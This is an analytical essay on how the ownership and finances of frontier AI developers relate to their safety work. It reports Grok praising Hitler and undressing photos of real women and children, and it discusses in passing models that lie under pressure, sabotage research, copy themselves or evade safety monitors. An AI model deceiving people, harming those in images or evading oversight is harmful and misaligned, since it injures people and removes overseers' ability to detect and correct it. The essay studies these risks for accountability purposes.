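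Musk has an unusually large financial stake for a founder with so many votes. If a safety delay took $10bn off SpaceX's value, he would lose between $4bn and $5bn. The same fall in value would lose Zuckerberg about $1.3bn at Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders about $1bn between them. A founder with a large stake loses more money if caution lowers the company's value, but he also has more to lose from a disaster.

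SpaceX's other businesses help pay for its AI. The company had a net loss of $4.9bn on revenue of $18.7bn in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that the AI business alone lost $6.4bn, while Starlink, the satellite internet service, brought in nearly 70% of revenue. Since the merger, someone harmed by a model might be able to claim against SpaceX's rocket and satellite assets as well as xAI's. By Shavell's reasoning, this should make Musk more careful, unless SpaceX keeps the AI work in a subsidiary that bears its own losses.

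### Grok's safety record

xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. The August version set a limit for MASK, a test of whether a model lies when a user puts pressure on it. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. A number makes the policy easy to check, but a model could lie very often and still pass.

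xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused two public scandals in 2025. In May, its replies to questions on other subjects began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and removed the new instructions.

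xAI launched a more capable model, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this. xAI published a report in August, about six weeks after the release. Its rivals had also published safety reports late, but usually not for models released straight after such an obvious failure.

The most serious known harm began in late December 2025, when users of X used Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to make them look undressed. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. The report relied partly on unnamed sources, and the three may have left for unrelated reasons. But Musk controlled both Grok and the network where the pictures appeared, so he could have ordered stronger filters at any time.

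xAI has been less careful than Musk's public statements would have led one to expect. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and in 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required safety tests of the largest models, although most other developers opposed it. He may believe that rules for all developers are worthwhile but that slowing down alone is not. That would explain his support for the bill and xAI's speed, but not why xAI lacked filters that would have cost little and prevented harm even if no other company had used them.

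### A company with no product

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and says its business model protects safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It still plans to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

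FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* counts about $8bn raised in three rounds by Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has roughly 50 employees. The last round with a reported valuation, in April 2025, valued the company at $32bn. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) names Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia among SSI's backers. NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in July, along with access to chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA didn't disclose the amount, which FutureSearch puts at $5bn.

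By mid-November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or research paper, including on safety, so nobody outside can judge whether its safety research has found anything useful. Nvidia said it had seen some of the work before investing, but it is not an independent judge of safety because it expects SSI to buy its chips.

SSI has not published how its votes are divided, so Sutskever's legal control is less certain than Zuckerberg's or Musk's. He turned down Meta's reported attempt to buy the company in 2025, and no investor forced a sale. Meta instead hired Gross, who was SSI's chief executive. Even with no products to sell, SSI could still lose staff to a rival able to offer them more money.

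Safe Superintelligence's stance has also softened. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said he was considering an earlier product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time, and that any release would be gradual. The essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* responds that a company without revenue is safer from its investors, because they have no sales figures to be disappointed by. This is close to Stein's result that managers face less pressure when investors can learn little about the future from current earnings.

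Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, had said publicly that a model would appear within days, but none did. If the pressure was real, Sutskever resisted it. FutureSearch estimates an 8% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026.

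SSI also has less to lose than the other three. The safety measure in the earlier example costs $1bn and removes a 2% chance of $200bn in harm five years later. SSI could lose at most the $32bn it is worth. Avoiding a 2% chance of that loss is worth $0.64bn, or about $0.4bn today at a 10% discount rate, which is less than the measure costs. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are each large enough for the measure to be worth buying if courts held them fully liable. SSI would buy it only if Sutskever cared about the people outside the company, whom he says SSI exists to benefit.

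SSI's single project creates another risk. The early-stage drug companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study kept testing weak drugs when they had plenty of cash and nothing else to work on. If SSI's research began to look dangerous, Sutskever could stop it only by giving up the one thing his company does, whereas Hassabis could cancel a model without putting Google out of business. SSI's investors would have little reason to make Sutskever stop if they still expected a profit.

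By releasing nothing, SSI gives up revenue and keeps its unfinished models from harming customers, but its secrecy may also affect other developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to hold back when a rival can build up a lead in private. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't tell how far ahead or behind SSI is, and they may not want to slow down while SSI has ten times as much computing power as before.

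### What the founders did with their freedom

The founders of these companies can keep spending on projects that outside investors dislike or can't evaluate. Zuckerberg kept losing money on virtual reality, Musk combined a loss-making AI company with SpaceX, and Sutskever raised billions without a product. All three had the freedom to be patient and used it on projects they believed in, but only Sutskever has made safety the stated purpose of his.

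Four companies are too few to measure the effect of founder control, particularly as they also differ in size, products and income. Google and xAI, for example, have very different finances, yet both released models before publishing safety reports. A long horizon makes safety spending possible, but the founder must also want it. Founder control did not prevent xAI from releasing Grok with inadequate filters, or Google from being less cautious about Bard than it had been about LaMDA.

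The protection also works against shareholders who want more safety. If every other Meta shareholder voted to make the company publish its safety test results before each release, they would have 39% of the votes and lose. Investors could refuse to buy shares in companies that give founders extra votes, but few do. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors therefore have little financial reason to insist on equal votes, although the gap in returns may exist because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand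 extra votes.

### When outsiders push for safety

Governments had more success in restricting Grok than shareholders could have had, because they could close their markets to it even though Musk kept his voting control. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the pictures in which it had undressed people, and officials in Britain and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users, and within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

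Lawsuits can also prompt safety changes quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, which it did by the end of September. It may already have been working on them, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up their release. Also in August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage when Reuters asked about it, and soon afterwards said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers.

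Paying customers have been less consistent. The US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200m with xAI six days after Grok praised Hitler, alongside similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The department was buying the models for other purposes and may have judged that Grok's posts on X did not matter for them.

A stock market listing can give outsiders useful information. SpaceX's prospectus contained the first audited figures on its AI losses, and American coal mines became safer when a law made their listed owners report safety records to investors. But AI developers don't have to report what they spend on safety. Regulators and families acted on Grok's pictures and ChatGPT's conversations because they could see them, but poor protection of a model's weights might stay hidden until someone had stolen the weights.

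## What developers spend on safety, compared by ownership

Nobody outside the frontier developers appears to know how much any of them spends on safety in total. Outsiders have to compare them using grants, team names, testing times, research papers and grades, each of which covers only part of their safety investment.

### Budgets, staff and computing power

Most of the published amounts are grants to outside researchers, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI committed $7.5m in February 2026 to an alignment research fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research distributes $5m–15m a year. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months at a time, and usually offers others $1,000 of free access to its models. The index lists no grant programmes at Meta or xAI.

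These grants are a poor guide to total spending. OpenAI's costs were $34bn in 2025, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $7.5m grant is about 0.02% of those costs, but OpenAI's own safety teams may cost far more than that. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's controlling owner, has also promised to invest at least $1bn in the year from March 2026. That money is separate from the company's budget and covers health as well as protection from AI risks.

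Stock market listings haven't revealed how much developers spend on safety. Listed companies must report their research and development costs, but they don't have to report safety spending separately. SpaceX's prospectus gave the losses of its AI business as a whole. Anthropic's prospectus runs to about 240,000 words, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that about 30% of them concern risks. Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing include the money Anthropic has raised, the money it still holds and the computing it has promised to buy, but no safety budget.

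The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety teams. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It had "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Google DeepMind has published one team's growth rates but not its size. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security work in November but hasn't said how many already worked there. Nobody can therefore calculate what share of any American developer's research staff works on safety.

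Even if a developer published the share of its resources that goes to safety, readers would need to know what it counted as safety. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on alignment, 150 on filters against misuse and 150 on security. Its safety share is 5% if it counts only alignment, 12.5% if it adds the filters and 20% if it counts all three.

No developer currently publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI made a rare promise to commit 20%, but it never released figures for what its safety team received.

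The revenue that developers give up for safety is even harder to count. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October exchange between Dario Amodei and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research, and its dropped promise to pause. Amodei answered with a list of steps that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological misuse, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. His list is good evidence that Anthropic has given up some revenue for safety, but comparing developers would require an amount for each step and a similar list from every rival.

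### Testing and published research

The evaluation group METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 working days before its release. Three weeks later, METR reported the same length of access to Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries. The 10 days cover only METR's access, and Anthropic's own testing may have taken much longer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, two companies said they had given an outside tester more than two weeks of continuous access.

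Time before release can also be the wrong measure. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their safety tests after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. A model could sabotage research or copy itself to other computers during that internal use, however long OpenAI then waited before releasing it.

Published research is easier to count. The institute extended researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of papers that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI. The list includes work on how models reason internally and on tests for dangerous abilities, but not on ordinary factual errors.

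| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts give minor and major papers equal weight and don't adjust for company size. They also omit any work a developer keeps private, as Google DeepMind sometimes does.

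### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

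The grades partly measure how much each company discloses, because the experts could judge only public material and survey answers, and xAI didn't return the survey. The grades also reflect the experts' views about which evidence matters most.

A bigger problem for comparing owners is that the experts grade ownership itself. One indicator is whether a company's legal structure protects safety from financial pressure, for example through public benefit corporation status or a profit cap. A company with such a structure may therefore get a better grade even if it behaves no differently. Converting the letters to points (a C is 2 and a B is 3) and averaging the six areas puts Anthropic 0.60 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Leaving out governance reduces the lead to 0.46 but doesn't change the order of the five American companies.

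### The developers side by side

The next table adds Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the institute did not grade. It omits developers' safety budgets and the shares of staff and computing they devote to safety because no current figures exist.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Listed PBC | Private PBC | Part of listed Alphabet | Listed company | Part of listed SpaceX | Private company |
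| Who has control | Trust and founders | OpenAI Foundation | Page and Brin | Zuckerberg | Musk | Not disclosed |
| Main source of cash | Investors and business customers | Investors and subscribers | Advertising | Advertising | SpaceX and its investors | Investors |
| Fixed obligations | $900.9bn of commitments | $730.4bn of contracts, mostly on undisclosed terms | Alphabet's debts and leases | Its own debts and leases | SpaceX's debts and leases | None disclosed |
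| Outside testing before release | Yes, including 10 working days for METR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No survey answer | No release |
| Safety papers since 2023 | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Index grade, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with bodies meant to put a mission before profit, have the two highest scores. But if the five graded American developers were ranked at random, those two would have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places.

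Google and Meta are the closest match in ownership. Both are publicly listed, have founders who hold a majority of the votes, and earn most of their revenue from advertising. Yet Google DeepMind has published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta and has a better safety grade, a difference that their form of ownership can't explain.

Richer companies also do not consistently do better. Meta has far more secure income than OpenAI but a lower grade. Based on the factory studies, one would expect the enormous computing bills facing Anthropic and OpenAI to hurt safety. This is a weak test, though, because many of those contracts are recent and most of the payments are still to come.

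Ownership seems to have made little difference to whether developers kept their promises to pause. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause voluntarily if their models became too dangerous. Axios also reported the finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation and the founders who control Google and Meta all allowed these changes, which suggests that the companies were responding to the competition they all face.

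### Before and after a change of structure

Comparing a developer with itself over time removes many of the permanent differences between companies. OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure in October 2025. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reports that OpenAI got a D+ or lower in the 2024 index. It got a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, which already reflected the new structure. But Google DeepMind also rose from a D+ or lower to a C over the same period without changing its legal form, so the restructuring probably wasn't the reason for OpenAI's improvement.

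OpenAI's grade then fell from a C+ to a C by July 2026. The grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also fell, and the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use, so tougher grading may explain part of the drop. OpenAI published five safety papers in the first five months of 2026. At that rate, its total for the year would match the 12 it published in 2024, well before the restructuring. Papers take months to write, so some of the work in the 2026 papers probably predates the restructuring.

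xAI went from a D to an F after SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Musk controlled it before and after the purchase, however, and the scandal over Grok's pictures of undressed people had begun before the deal. xAI published no safety papers at any point, including before it gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024.

Anthropic's trust gained a separate right to elect four directors in February 2026, and the company's grade was a C+ both before and after. Anthropic published papers at almost the same rate in early 2026 as in 2025. It is too early to judge the effect of its stock market listing, because all the grades and paper counts predate it. Anthropic has also paused general releases, so there is no later model to compare with METR's 10 days.

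Meta's results on these measures changed even though Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes throughout. It published five papers in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, and its grade rose from a D to a D+. Any effect of ownership would have to be larger than these changes to be noticeable.

### Other explanations

Founders' beliefs may explain both a company's structure and its safety work. Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they created the trust, and they might have published just as much research without it. The same problem applies to the studies of Danish foundations.

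Researchers also choose where to work. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, joined Anthropic in 2024. Such moves may raise one developer's paper count and lower another's without increasing the industry's total safety research.

Model capability matters too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models in the United States as well as the best grades. A developer with a weaker model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for, so it may do less safety work and still pose less risk.

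Developers also have different customers. Businesses supply about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to InterCapital, while OpenAI depends mostly on consumers. A bank that uses a model in its own systems is likely to demand more evidence of reliability than someone using a free chatbot.

Governments can also force changes, whoever owns the company. The institute notes that five American developers published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release, so the time the model was unavailable is not evidence of its owners' patience.

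The developers differ in ownership and in these five other factors. Even if each of these six had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the table has only six developers. Adding the Chinese and European companies from the index would help a little, but those companies also have different regulators and mostly weaker models.

### Low risk despite weak safeguards

Outsiders could not judge how safe a developer is from its safety budget alone, even if they knew the exact figure. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models carried a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's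 safeguards or alignment training would prevent one.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If they are right, Anthropic could have spent twice or half as much on monitoring and the risk in July would still have been low. But the risk could rise with the next model even if Anthropic increased its budget, because a more capable model could do more harm and might be better at evading the monitors.

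The review was short and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A developer can also pay for protection that isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding an 11-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. Its safety budget would still have included those filters during those months.

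METR's other reviews show how much its conclusions depend on the quality of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR had much more access in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

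### The White House commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia will soon have to show that they have carried out the same safety measures. They signed an accord at the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball calls the accord a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). SpaceX is now responsible for xAI's part in the accord.

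The accord had no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
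| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first two promises by renaming an existing team and signing a contract.

Because all six companies have the same deadlines, whether they have a safety team will be weak evidence about their owners. The companies may differ in how much their auditors can see and whether they publish the auditors' findings. They could differ most in their board committees. OpenAI's Foundation appoints the company's directors and Anthropic's trust chooses most of its board, while Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to choose most of the directors at SpaceX and Meta. A director at either company can be independent of management under stock exchange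 rules and still owe the seat to the founder whose decisions the committee reviews.

### What developers would have to publish

A fair comparison needs the same outsiders to ask every developer the same questions. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so companies with different owners can accept a common assessment.

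For spending, each developer could report how many people worked on safety and how much computing power they used, along with the same figures for all its research. It should count each person once and separate work that protects customers from work that protects outsiders. For testing, it could give the dates when outside testers got a model, its own staff began using it widely, and it went on sale. It could also list the releases it delayed or cancelled for safety and estimate the lost revenue.

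Results matter more than any of these. An auditor could plant examples of dangerous behaviour and report how many a developer's monitors caught, or check whether the developer's filters had been running all year. The filter check might have found Anthropic's gap within weeks.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. But METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. An auditor with that right can publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it, and readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

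Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs its products could impose on other people. Delaware already requires statements from public benefit corporations, but expanding them would leave out Google, Meta and SpaceX. A comparison would need a rule that covers every large developer, whatever its legal form. Several years of such reports would let researchers check whether a developer's safety work changed after its owners or finances did, as Cohn and Wardlaw did with factory injuries.
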